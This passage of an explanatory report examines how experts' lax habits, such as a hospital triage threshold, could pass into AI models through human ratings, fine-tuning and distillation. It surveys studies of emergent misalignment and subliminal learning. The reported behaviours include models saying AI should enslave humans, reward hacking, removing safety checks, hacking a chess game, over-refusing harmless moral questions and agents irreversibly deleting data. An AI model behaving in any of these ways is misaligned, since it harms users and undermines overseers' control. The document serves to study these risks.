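In the role Coyne calls *extension*, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. OpenAI's 2022 pipeline worked largely this way. The researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they favoured raters who agreed with them. If experts and the public differ under this arrangement, the designers' view prevails, and the designers can overrule either group without inconsistency. A hardened norm among the experts then matters only if the designers share it or don't notice it.

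Raters can also supply *evidence*. On factual questions, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, a developer should listen to people with the relevant knowledge, who are usually experts. But Coyne points out that people in a particular situation may notice harms that outsiders miss, as the patients with painful knees did. For questions about what a community finds offensive, the public is the better source, because those questions are about the public's own opinion.

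The third role is *authority*. A representative group of citizens may be entitled to decide how a system should behave, as a jury or legislature decides a question, even if its members know no more than anyone else. Coyne recommends this for political controversies. Experts have no special standing here, so a developer who discarded the public's ratings because specialists disagreed with them would defeat the purpose of consulting the public.

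In triage, nurses know more than the public about how often patients who score 6 get worse, but the patients who would be left waiting have at least as good a claim to decide how many needless calls are worth making to catch one emergency. A nurse who picks between Answer A and Answer B answers both questions at once. Coyne's main recommendation is to separate such questions and to choose, instruct and check raters differently for each.

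Asking separate questions would help to locate a hardened norm, but experts may not be able to judge each one independently. The psychiatrists' ratings of the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that they formed one overall impression of the risk and used it for both. If a hospital asked its nurses for a probability, their answers might still reflect their old threshold.

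The raters' role also determines which quality checks make sense. Many developers measure how well raters agree with one another or with answers the designers prepared. Coyne argues that these checks suit raters whose role is extension or factual evidence, but make no sense when raters are supposed to represent a varied public.

If the experts' norms have hardened, these checks could do damage even on factual questions. Suppose eight of ten nurses let patients with a 6 wait, and the hospital drops raters who often disagree with the rest. It will drop the two nurses who still follow the protocol first. The remaining labels will look cleaner, and a reward model will fit them better.

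Experts and the public sometimes agree. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) asked 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists to rate answers to real questions, some written by therapists and some by language models. Both groups rated the models' answers as clearer, more respectful and more supportive than the therapists'. Any careful reader can judge these qualities. The study is less informative about the thresholds that professionals develop through practice, such as when to send someone to hospital.

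### Written standards

Developers can depend less on raters' habits by writing down what the model should do. OpenAI publishes a specification for its models, and Anthropic publishes a constitution. In constitutional AI, a language model compares answers against written principles, and its judgments replace many of the human ratings. A written rule stays the same when the raters change, and people outside the company can read it and object to it.

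*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli et al., 2026) provides some evidence that detailed rules also make experts more consistent. Clinicians used a rubric to rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. The rubric broke each of five aspects of safety into specific behaviours, such as whether the chatbot asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts.

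The clinicians' agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement among Jafari's psychiatrists was 0.15 on the same measure. This difference weakens Jafari's argument that further calibration could do little about such disagreements.

The comparison isn't exact. Bentley and colleagues used whole conversations and broader categories. Their six raters all worked for Spring Health, which developed the rubric, and received feedback between batches. The clinicians still disagreed on about a quarter of the ratings, most often between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

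Some of the improvement came from settling questions in advance. Under the rubric, a chatbot that fails to remind users that it is an AI is suboptimal but not dangerous. Two of Jafari's psychiatrists disagreed about this point, but Bentley's clinicians didn't have to resolve it because the rubric's writers had already decided it. Agreement of this kind shows that raters can follow a standard, but not whether the standard is right. If a rubric's writers share a hardened norm, the rubric will make everyone apply that norm more consistently.

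General principles leave more to the judgment of whoever applies them. Two nurses could both sincerely follow a rule that a chatbot should refer people to a doctor "when appropriate", even if one escalates at 7 and the other at 5. Principles also conflict. In the two datasets that Buyl and colleagues examined, at least two of the 21 principles favoured different answers in 15% to 20% of pairs. In many of the other pairs, no principle favoured either answer.

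Even when the principles favoured the same answer, people chose the other one 29% of the time in one dataset and 14% in the second. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The raters had not been asked to apply those principles, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, decided which answer each principle favoured. Some of the apparent departures must be GPT-4o's misreadings or the raters' ordinary mistakes. Still, the figures show how far human ratings can differ from a reasonable set of principles when raters aren't told to follow it.

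When a model interprets the principles, the raters' habits have less direct influence. Coyne suggests that the model's interpretation comes from its pre-training text and may reflect what communities commonly think. For a medical principle, that text includes the everyday writing of professionals who may have relaxed the official protocols. According to an early account by Anthropic, quoted by Buyl and colleagues, the model drew one principle at a time when comparing answers, so the constitution gave no rule for weighing one principle against another.

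Model judges can be very consistent. Bentley and colleagues gave four language models the rubric the clinicians had used and ran each model five times on the same conversations. Each model agreed with itself at between 0.92 and 0.98, and GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians' majority view at 0.81. But the four judges missed between 15% and 23% of the behaviours that the clinicians had put in the most dangerous category, and training a model on a judge's ratings will teach it any mistakes the judge makes consistently.

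A precise rule leaves the least to interpretation. A model judge could apply the triage protocol as written without tiring on a busy night. But if the senior nurses were right about the 5s and 6s, following the protocol would discard what they had learned. The hospital would also need some way to check the judge. If it did this by comparing the judge's ratings with the senior nurses' ratings and rewriting the instructions until the two agreed, it would bring back the threshold of 7.

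## How a lowered standard in one task spreads to others

Suppose the hospital's triage system is a language model that also answers staff questions about drug doses and discharge letters. It has learned from the senior nurses to let patients who score 6 wait. It might do this only in triage, or it might also become less strict about allergy checks, although none of the examples it learned from showed a nurse skipping one.

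Researchers found in 2025 that training an AI system on bad examples in one narrow task can make it behave badly across many others, an effect they call *emergent misalignment*. Most of their experiments used examples far worse than a slack triage threshold, so it is less clear whether a hardened norm would spread in the same way.

### Insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an experiment they first published in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security hole. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the hole. On new programming tasks, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

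The researchers asked the model eight questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. It suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband, and it said that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, and the effect nearly disappeared in weaker models.

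Betley and colleagues ran controls to find out why models trained on insecure code misbehaved broadly. Models trained in the same way on secure code did not misbehave, so programming data alone wasn't responsible. The insecure-code training also hadn't simply removed the models' safeguards, since they usually still refused harmful requests. Models trained to comply with such requests did comply, but they didn't show the broad misbehaviour.

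### Bad professional advice

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues studied something closer to professional conduct by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. In one example that Betley and colleagues reproduce, a user asks what gear matters most for kayaking in rapids. The assistant replies that with a sturdy kayak, a helmet and life jacket "aren't strictly necessary". A guide might say the same after years of trips without an accident.

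Models trained on these data sets gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. But the data contained only bad advice, while a guide with a hardened norm also gives plenty of good advice.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), by a team at OpenAI, extended the result to eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. The team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each subject, with correct and incorrect answers. Models trained on the incorrect answers became misaligned to a similar degree whatever the subject, while those trained on the correct answers did not become misaligned. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. The choice of profession seems to matter little, but GPT-4o wrote all the advice in much the same way, which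 may have made the subjects look more alike than they are.

### A character that acts elsewhere

The leading explanation is that in learning to predict text by many kinds of people during pre-training, a model forms internal patterns that represent kinds of character, including careless and malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad medical answers can then strengthen the pattern for a bad character, which makes all of those answers more likely at once. Because a character's views extend to other subjects, the model's answers to questions about money and marriage change as well.

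A simplified calculation shows when the bad character should win. Suppose a careless character gives bad advice 90% of the time and a careful one 1% of the time. Each bad answer in the training data multiplies the odds in favour of the careless character by 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90. Each good answer divides them by 0.99 ÷ 0.10 = 9.9. If a share *f* of the answers is bad, the logarithm of the odds changes by this much per answer, on average:

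f × ln 90 − (1 − f) × ln 9.9

This is positive when *f* is above about 34%. Real training doesn't weigh evidence so neatly, but the calculation suggests why a hardened norm might not spread to other tasks. A calibrated senior and a hardened one both let 80% of their patients with a 6 wait, so each such decision multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, and the records don't make the careless character more likely. That changes if the model represents a careful nurse as someone who always follows the protocol, because then every patient left waiting is evidence of carelessness.

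Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They searched about 2.1 million features for ones that became more active after training on bad advice. The one with the strongest effect on misalignment responds most to quotes from morally dubious people, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. When they strengthened it in the ordinary GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers. Weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour.

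This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour. Two papers from summer 2026 support the account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports experiments on a persona pattern extracted before any bad training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found that bad training strengthened features for sarcasm and manipulation and weakened those for refusal, crisis response and empathetic language. For a hospital, weaker crisis response is probably a greater concern than talk of enslaving humans.

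Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far 822 test questions lay from the training data in the original model's internal representation. After training, the model's answers were less evil the further a question lay from that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. When they gave a model a persona through its instructions, distance made no difference. They conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data rather than a wholesale change of character.

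The researchers also tested whether all misaligned models share one internal direction, as earlier work had suggested. They found such a direction in a model trained on insecure code, but removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse. This is evidence against a single direction common to all misaligned models, though it doesn't undo OpenAI's finding that changing one feature changes behaviour. The cause was still in dispute in November, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

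The hospital has reason for concern under either explanation. If Li and colleagues are right, a system that learns lax standards in triage should become lax in its other advice to patients sooner than in its answers about world government, and the hospital uses the system to advise patients.

### When the user asked for it

In another control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. The broad misbehaviour vanished. They therefore suggest that the misbehaviour depends on the perceived intent behind the answers as well as their content. Writing insecure code is malicious or careless when the user doesn't know about the security holes, but helpful when the user needs them for a class.

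This matters for hardened norms because experts usually have reasons for their shortcuts. A senior nurse would explain that nearly all patients who score 6 turn out to be fine. If the model learned her reason along with her decisions, it might treat them as the judgement of a conscientious nurse, and it might not become lax in other tasks. But a triage file records scores and decisions and seldom includes the reasons for them.

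The control also doesn't quite fit the nurse's case, because it changed what the user wanted, and a patient left in the waiting room has not asked for a lower standard. An excuse from the assistant may do much less to prevent misalignment than a change in the user's request. The kayaking answer included an excuse, and models trained on that kind of advice still became misaligned. Li and colleagues rewrote insecure code as conversational advice, and in one example the assistant dismisses a stricter check as "unnecessary fussiness". They found that the advice caused more misalignment than code with the same content, so such excuses evidently didn't prevent it. But neither team compared good excuses with bad ones, and the nurse's may be a good one.

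Even the legitimate request offers less protection than it first seemed to. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the same educational data and found that the misaligned answers returned when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose. The model had apparently learned to behave badly in that setting, which the original tests had not covered.

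### Inoculation prompting

Developers can supply a benign explanation themselves. In *inoculation prompting*, they add to the training examples an instruction to show the unwanted trait, and leave that instruction out when people use the model. The model then learns the trait as something it does on request.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first demonstrated this with languages. They trained GPT-4.1 on a set of answers, half in Spanish and half in French, and it then answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples during training, the model answered new questions in French.

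Tan and colleagues then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three data sets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code. This almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention any fault had no such effect, so the meaning of the words mattered. They suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on its general character to change. They think the educational requests in Betley's control worked in the same way.

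The inoculated models still wrote insecure code. In the hospital, a general instruction of this kind might stop the seniors' laxity from spreading to allergy checks but leave the threshold of 7 in place. The hospital would probably have to describe the threshold to remove it too.

Specific instructions can work. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming answers that all produced the result expected in one visible test without solving the problem. During training, they told the model to write code that would pass only that test. With two of the four wordings they tried, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. But the hospital can only write such an instruction if it has noticed that its nurses escalate late.

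The method also depends on wording. In a test with flattering answers about mathematics, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Instructions that drew out the bad behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five tests. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that the instructions used against emergent misalignment often failed to draw it out, perhaps because the untrained model refused to follow them.

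Dubiński and colleagues also found that inoculated models behaved well under ordinary conditions, but an instruction similar to the one used in training could trigger the misbehaviour, even if it meant the opposite. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the model trained on its own answers or when the examples included reasoning.

### Smaller doses

Hardened experts do most things well, so a realistic data set would contain a few lapses among many good decisions. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but in programming it appeared only once 75% of the answers contained insecure code. With 5% incorrect answers, the model still passed every test of its behaviour, but the toxic persona feature had already become more active. A few shortcuts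 in a large data set might therefore change a model internally even when its behaviour shows no general harm.

The tests may have missed effects when insecure code made up only a small share of the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation, then asked Betley's eight questions both in the usual way and with an added instruction to write the answer inside a piece of Python code, which made the questions look more like the training data.

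| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, usual questions | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, usual questions | GPT-4.1, code format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The percentages show how many answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, more than quadrupling the share of insecure code in the training mixture made little difference, but the format of the question had a very large effect. Questions in the code format still produced some misaligned answers when insecure code was only 5% of the mixture. Diluting the insecure code seems to have limited the misbehaviour to situations that resembled the training data, more than it reduced the misbehaviour overall.

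The cue for misaligned answers can also be a topic. When a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest was harmless recipes without fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the prompt described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. By analogy, a triage model might answer general questions correctly but be too lax with anything that reads like a nurse's note.

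Other results on how much bad data it takes are hard to reconcile. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that mixing 1% to 5% bad examples into clean data was enough to make models substantially more dishonest. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, saw noticeable moral effects in finance, health and law only when more than 75% of the data was wrong. Their paper deserves little weight, because elsewhere it states that 10% to 25% wrong data raised dangerous outputs tenfold. The studies also measured different things, and dishonesty may appear with less bad data than a wish to rule the world does.

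Misalignment also depends on more than the percentage of bad examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that it usually rises as a model fits the bad data more closely, so training longer on the same examples could matter as much as adding more. When no good examples are mixed in, very few bad ones are needed to cause misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 300 examples, 5% of a set of bad career advice. Between 20% and 60% of a model's answers were misaligned, depending on which examples they chose.

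### Milder faults

A hardened norm is also less serious than poisoned fish. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This doesn't show that less serious errors cause more misalignment, because "subtly" here means harder to notice, and such advice can be just as dangerous. Part of the difference may also come from the scoring, since models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the graders classed as incoherent instead of misaligned.

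The subtle errors tended to activate a different feature inside the model, one for understatement, which responds to text that plays down how much something matters. That sounds more like a hardened professional than a toxic persona does, but the label researchers give to a single feature is weak evidence.

An example's apparent harmfulness only partly predicts its effect. Paulo and colleagues used a program that detects harmful content to score the bad career advice in their training data. Removing the 20% it rated most harmful made no significant difference to the trained model. When they instead removed the 20% their own method rated most influential, the misalignment rate fell from about 45% to 40%.

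Some harmless training data can also have this effect. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it began to give misaligned answers to other questions. Training on popular tastes did not do this. Perhaps the model links odd preferences with other departures from what people approve of. If oddness causes the effect, training on a hardened norm may be fairly unlikely to affect other tasks, since a shortcut that most of a profession takes isn't odd. The shortcut will also have appeared many times in the pre-training data, so the model has to change less to reproduce it.

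Cheating on tests is closer to a professional shortcut, because the work looks finished. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Tan and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that training on low-stakes examples of reward hacking causes some emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained two models to cheat on programming tests and found no emergent misalignment on their main measure. But both models became more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools they did not have, and to remove safety checks that blocked a goal. A moderate lapse may therefore spread as a tendency to bluff and cut corners, which a test for overtly malicious behavior would miss.

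Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mistakes that people had actually made, using insecure code from public software projects and wrong answers to mathematics questions. This is the closest evidence to a real expert's lapses. Once they excluded models that had become incoherent, under 1% of answers were misaligned. The toxic persona feature was barely active, and the effects of flawed human data were only slightly worse than those of good human data, and not consistently so. These results are the best reason to doubt that an ordinary hardened norm would make a model broadly misaligned.

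This evidence isn't conclusive, because a programmer who leaves a security hole by accident would fix it if someone pointed it out, whereas a hardened nurse would defend her decision. The results are also sensitive to details that have nothing to do with conduct. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the length of the training answers could change whether misalignment seemed permanent or reversible, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that misalignment rates shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. A direct test would be to train one model on the decisions of lenient nurses and another on those of strict ones, then ask both about allergies.

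## Distillation from a teacher model

The hospital's triage model may be too large to run on the tablets its nurses carry, so its engineers distil it into a smaller one. They know that the large model learned a threshold of 7 from the senior nurses. They don't want the small model to learn it too, so they delete every conversation about triage from the small model's training data. Whether this works depends on whether the large model's other answers still contain information about the threshold, and on how the small model learns from them.

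### Three forms of distillation

In the simplest form, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. This is behavioural cloning with a model as the demonstrator.

The student can also learn from the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). It adjusts its own probabilities to match, so it learns from likely tokens the teacher didn't produce as well as from those it did.

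In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. Training makes the student more likely to write tokens that the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does, and less likely to write the others.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, give the quantity that each form tries to make small. If S and T are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to a token, these are, for each position in the text:

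- training on the teacher's text: −log S, for the token the teacher wrote
- matching the teacher's probabilities: T × log(T ÷ S), added up over all possible tokens
- on-policy distillation: log S − log T, for the token the student wrote

Suppose a reply to a patient who scores 6 begins "You should", and the next word will be "wait" or "come". The teacher gives "wait" a probability of 60%, and the student gives it 30%. A student that trains on the teacher's text sees only one of these words per reply, so it needs many replies to learn that "wait" appears 60% of the time, while a student that matches probabilities gets that figure straight away. The matching student's loss is 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 0.19, and it reaches zero only when the student also gives "wait" a probability of 60%.

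In the on-policy form, the student writes "come" in seven replies out of ten and receives a penalty of ln(0.7 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.56 each time. When it writes "wait", it receives a bonus of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.69. These scores gradually shift the student towards "wait", even though the teacher writes no replies. But the teacher can only score what the student writes, so this form mostly changes how often the student does things it already sometimes does.

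Meta used versions of all three to train Muse Glimmer.

### Habits that show in the teacher's answers

If the engineers leave the triage conversations in, the small model will learn to let patients with a 6 wait, much as the large one learned it from the nurses. The large model may even teach the habit more effectively than the nurses did, because it can write a million replies that all show it, with none from a stricter colleague mixed in.

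Developers often distil reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, from stronger ones. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) looked for side effects by comparing distilled reasoning models with matched models that had only learned to follow instructions.

| Measure | Matched models | Distilled reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers under neutral instructions | 4.91% | 10.50% |
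| Stereotyped answers when instructions encourage bias but name no group | 1.82% | 8.75% |
| Toxicity score under neutral instructions | 17.72% | 20.28% |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.14% | 52.49% |
| Refusals to answer harmless moral questions | 0.52% | 32.00% |
| Private details leaked after examples that encourage leaking | 96.53% | 49.70% |

Privacy improved a lot and toxicity rose only slightly. Stereotyping roughly doubled under neutral instructions, and moral judgement got worse. A separate score for resisting harmful requests fell from 80% to 20%.

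Kini and colleagues suggest that distillation can pass on or amplify a teacher's biases. Their comparison can't establish this, because it includes no students trained by a less biased teacher. They also found that reinforcement learning without a teacher raised stereotyping further, to 14.40%. Some of the increase after distillation may therefore come from learning to reason rather than from the teacher.

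Researchers can isolate the teacher's influence by training two student models on the same tasks, labelled by teachers that differ in one respect. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) did this with teachers trained on the opinions of different demographic groups. Each teacher labelled data for ordinary tasks, and a student trained on those labels. The students consistently took on their own teacher's preferences even though the data contained no questions about opinions. The effect was strongest when the opinions concerned religion.

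### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known demonstration in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a language model to love owls, then had this teacher continue sequences of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". They discarded any reply that was not a plain list in a strict format, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, and then asked the copy about its favourite animal.

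Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the version published in Nature, reports that a GPT-4.1 student named its teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The second student was a control, since training on numbers could by itself have changed the model's preferences.

Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned through training on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the sequences it generated, but the student trained on them still gave harmful answers. They repeated the experiment with the teacher's worked solutions to maths problems, keeping only those that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. That student also became misaligned, while students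 of aligned teachers did not.

To check whether the filters had missed something, the researchers read many examples and asked language models to look for the trait in the data, but did not find it. The results with different student models are stronger evidence against a missed reference to owls. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano passed the preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, a model from another company, which should have been able to learn from such a reference. The preference did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which were probably trained from the same starting point. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the Nature version, therefore limits the effect to teachers and students with the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

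In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits more complicated than a love of owls, which any model can be told to have. They pushed a teacher to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students that learned from this teacher's probabilities on number sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of ordinary teachers did not hack more than the original. Cheating under pressure to win is closer to a professional's shortcut than a favourite animal is, but this teacher cheated in nearly every game, whereas a hardened nurse does most things properly.

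### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved that a single training step on any output of the teacher, whatever its subject, moves the student towards the teacher. This holds if the step is small enough and both models started from the same *weights*, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts.

A simplified version of the argument needs only a little algebra. Training on the senior nurses' decisions has shifted the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*, a list with one entry per weight. The student still has the original weights. Take any question, for instance one about cooking, and let *g* list how strongly the model's output on that question responds to each weight. Because the shift is small, the two models' outputs differ by g · d, which means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A training step of size η that reduces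 the squared difference between the outputs changes the student's weights by:

change = η × (g · d) × g

To see how far this goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by *d*:

change · d = η × (g · d)²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. At worst, it brings the student no closer, which happens if the answer about cooking doesn't depend on what the nurses changed.

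In a model with two weights, the nurses' data might have shifted the teacher's weights by 3 and 1 (in thousandths), while the cooking answer might change by 1 and −2 per unit increase in each weight. Then g · d is 1, and a step of size 0.1 moves the student's weights by 0.1 and −0.2. The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the overall distance to the teacher still shrinks from 3.16 to 3.14.

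If the models start from different weights, the gap between their outputs also reflects their other differences, so it no longer equals g · d and the square disappears.

The theorem covers one small training step, whereas real training takes thousands of larger ones. Moving closer to the teacher's weights also doesn't guarantee that the student acquires any particular habit, since the weights may become more similar in ways that have nothing to do with triage. Still, Cloud and colleagues obtained the effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise digits without seeing any in training and without training on the outputs that name them. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning on seven further tasks.

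### What carries the trait

A teacher that loves owls must produce numbers that differ in some way from those of a teacher that doesn't. According to Askin and colleagues, earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to a small set of tokens, the only ones that would differ if a teacher with a different trait had written the text.

In very small models, the order of the numbers may not matter. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then drew numbers at random with the same frequencies. These random lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models with 160 million parameters, and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the teacher's numbers across its replies removed most of the effect. A filter designed to remove the signal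 from one model might therefore miss it in another.

### Misalignment from a teacher that writes nothing

On-policy distillation looks like a safer choice, because the student never reads the teacher's text. Askin and colleagues tested whether misalignment passes anyway.

They sorted requests into 12 kinds by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They made each teacher misaligned by training it on harmful answers to one kind of request. The student started as a copy of the teacher from before that training, and learned from the teacher on harmless requests. When the teacher wrote the answers, another model removed any that were still harmful.

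The table gives the share of the students' answers that were misaligned but coherent. Both students and teachers were based on Llama 3.1 8B. The teachers averaged 83.3%, and the original model 6.7%.

| Requests used in distillation | Training on the teacher's text | On-policy distillation | Matching the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 57.6% | 67.2% | 71.5% |
| Maths problems | 25.6% | 24.5% | 31.8% |

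With general requests, on-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than the teacher's text did. The student picked up (67.2 − 6.7) ÷ (83.3 − 6.7) ≈ 0.79 of the teacher's increase in misalignment over the original model, compared with 0.66 from the teacher's text and 0.85 from its full probabilities.

The student might have written some harmful answers that the teacher's scores then reinforced. Askin and colleagues tested this by deleting such answers, 15% to 20% of what the student wrote, before each update. After the same number of passes through the data, the student was as misaligned as without the filter. The teacher's scores on acceptable answers evidently changed the student.

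The general requests included advice and tutoring, which the researchers also used in their tests. Slightly reckless advice could have passed the filter. This explanation is less plausible for the maths problems, which had a weaker effect even though there were more than six times as many. Some misalignment passed to the students even when the text was the textbook's own solutions and the teacher supplied only probabilities, with about 22% of those students' answers misaligned.

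The data influence how much misalignment the student inherits, but where it appears depends mainly on the teacher. Askin and colleagues showed this with one teacher that was misaligned in medical tutoring and another that was misaligned in summarising sports texts. Students of the medical teacher gave misaligned answers to 65.2% of medical tutoring requests. The figure was still 61.5% when the sports teacher wrote the text and the medical teacher only provided probabilities for it. It fell to 5.0% when the medical teacher wrote the text and the sports teacher provided the probabilities.

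Misalignment also depended more on the type of task than on the subject. If this pattern holds, a teacher that gives lax advice about chest pain should pass on lax advice about money more readily than careless summaries of patients' notes. The hospital's engineers would miss the lax advice about money if they tested the small model only on medical questions.

The same methods can also transfer good conduct. When Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students an aligned teacher, all three forms of distillation brought the students back close to the original model's behaviour. This worked even when the training text was the harmful data that had caused the misalignment, because the teacher's probabilities counteracted it. Good conduct also transferred more completely than bad conduct. Askin and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had received extensive safety training earlier,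 so the aligned teacher was restoring behaviour the students had already learned.

### Milder teachers

Teachers that misbehave 83% of the time are a poor model of a hospital system with one slack threshold. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) varied how much they weakened the teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests, then trained students built from the same model on its answers to harmless prompts. They calculated a corrected pass-through by subtracting the result for a student whose teacher was intact.

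With Llama 2, the student picked up little of the teacher's harmful compliance when that compliance was moderate. When the teacher complied with 45% of harmful requests, the student complied with 5%, a pass-through of 0.07. The student's rate jumped to 25%, and the pass-through to 0.25, only when the teacher complied with 94%. Qwen2.5 had no such threshold. Its pass-through was already 0.32 when the teacher complied with 23% of requests, and it reached 0.61 with the worst teacher.

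If hardened norms behave like these refusals, the hospital's choice of model could determine whether a mild norm passes from teacher to student. The estimates for mild faults are rough because each rate comes from only 100 test prompts.

### An agent that deletes files

A bad habit can do more direct damage in an agent, which acts on a computer by itself, than in a chatbot, which only gives advice. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher agent on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right solution, such as removing a spam account. The teacher then wrote plans for harmless jobs like listing files. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "wipe" or "clean", and trained a student on the rest.

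The student was tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as deciding whether to delete or merely suspend an account that had broken the rules. The student's first real action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

Some of this increase was unrelated to deletion, because the student also learned the teacher's habit of writing short plans that immediately committed to one action. To account for this, Dang and colleagues trained a control student whose teacher had seen the same 150 tasks with reversible solutions. The control student acted destructively in 6.9% of trials. In a more realistic test, where the agents could look things up before acting and their actions took effect, the student of the deleting teacher irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the original model.

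The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Three repetitions of the main experiment gave rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The student models mostly obeyed instructions that forbade destruction, so the habit appeared mainly where they had discretion. Hardened norms cause harm in similar situations, since a nurse who waits too long usually does so where the rules leave room for judgement.

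#### What the filter does

A second check, in which a language model looked for any hint of destructive intent, removed only one of 1,200 plans, and the students became no safer. The first filter may have helped to transmit the habit, because it removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers'. In one repetition, plans survived for only 22 of the 60 jobs. The pattern of missing jobs could itself carry information to the student, and nobody could detect that by reading the remaining plans one at a time.

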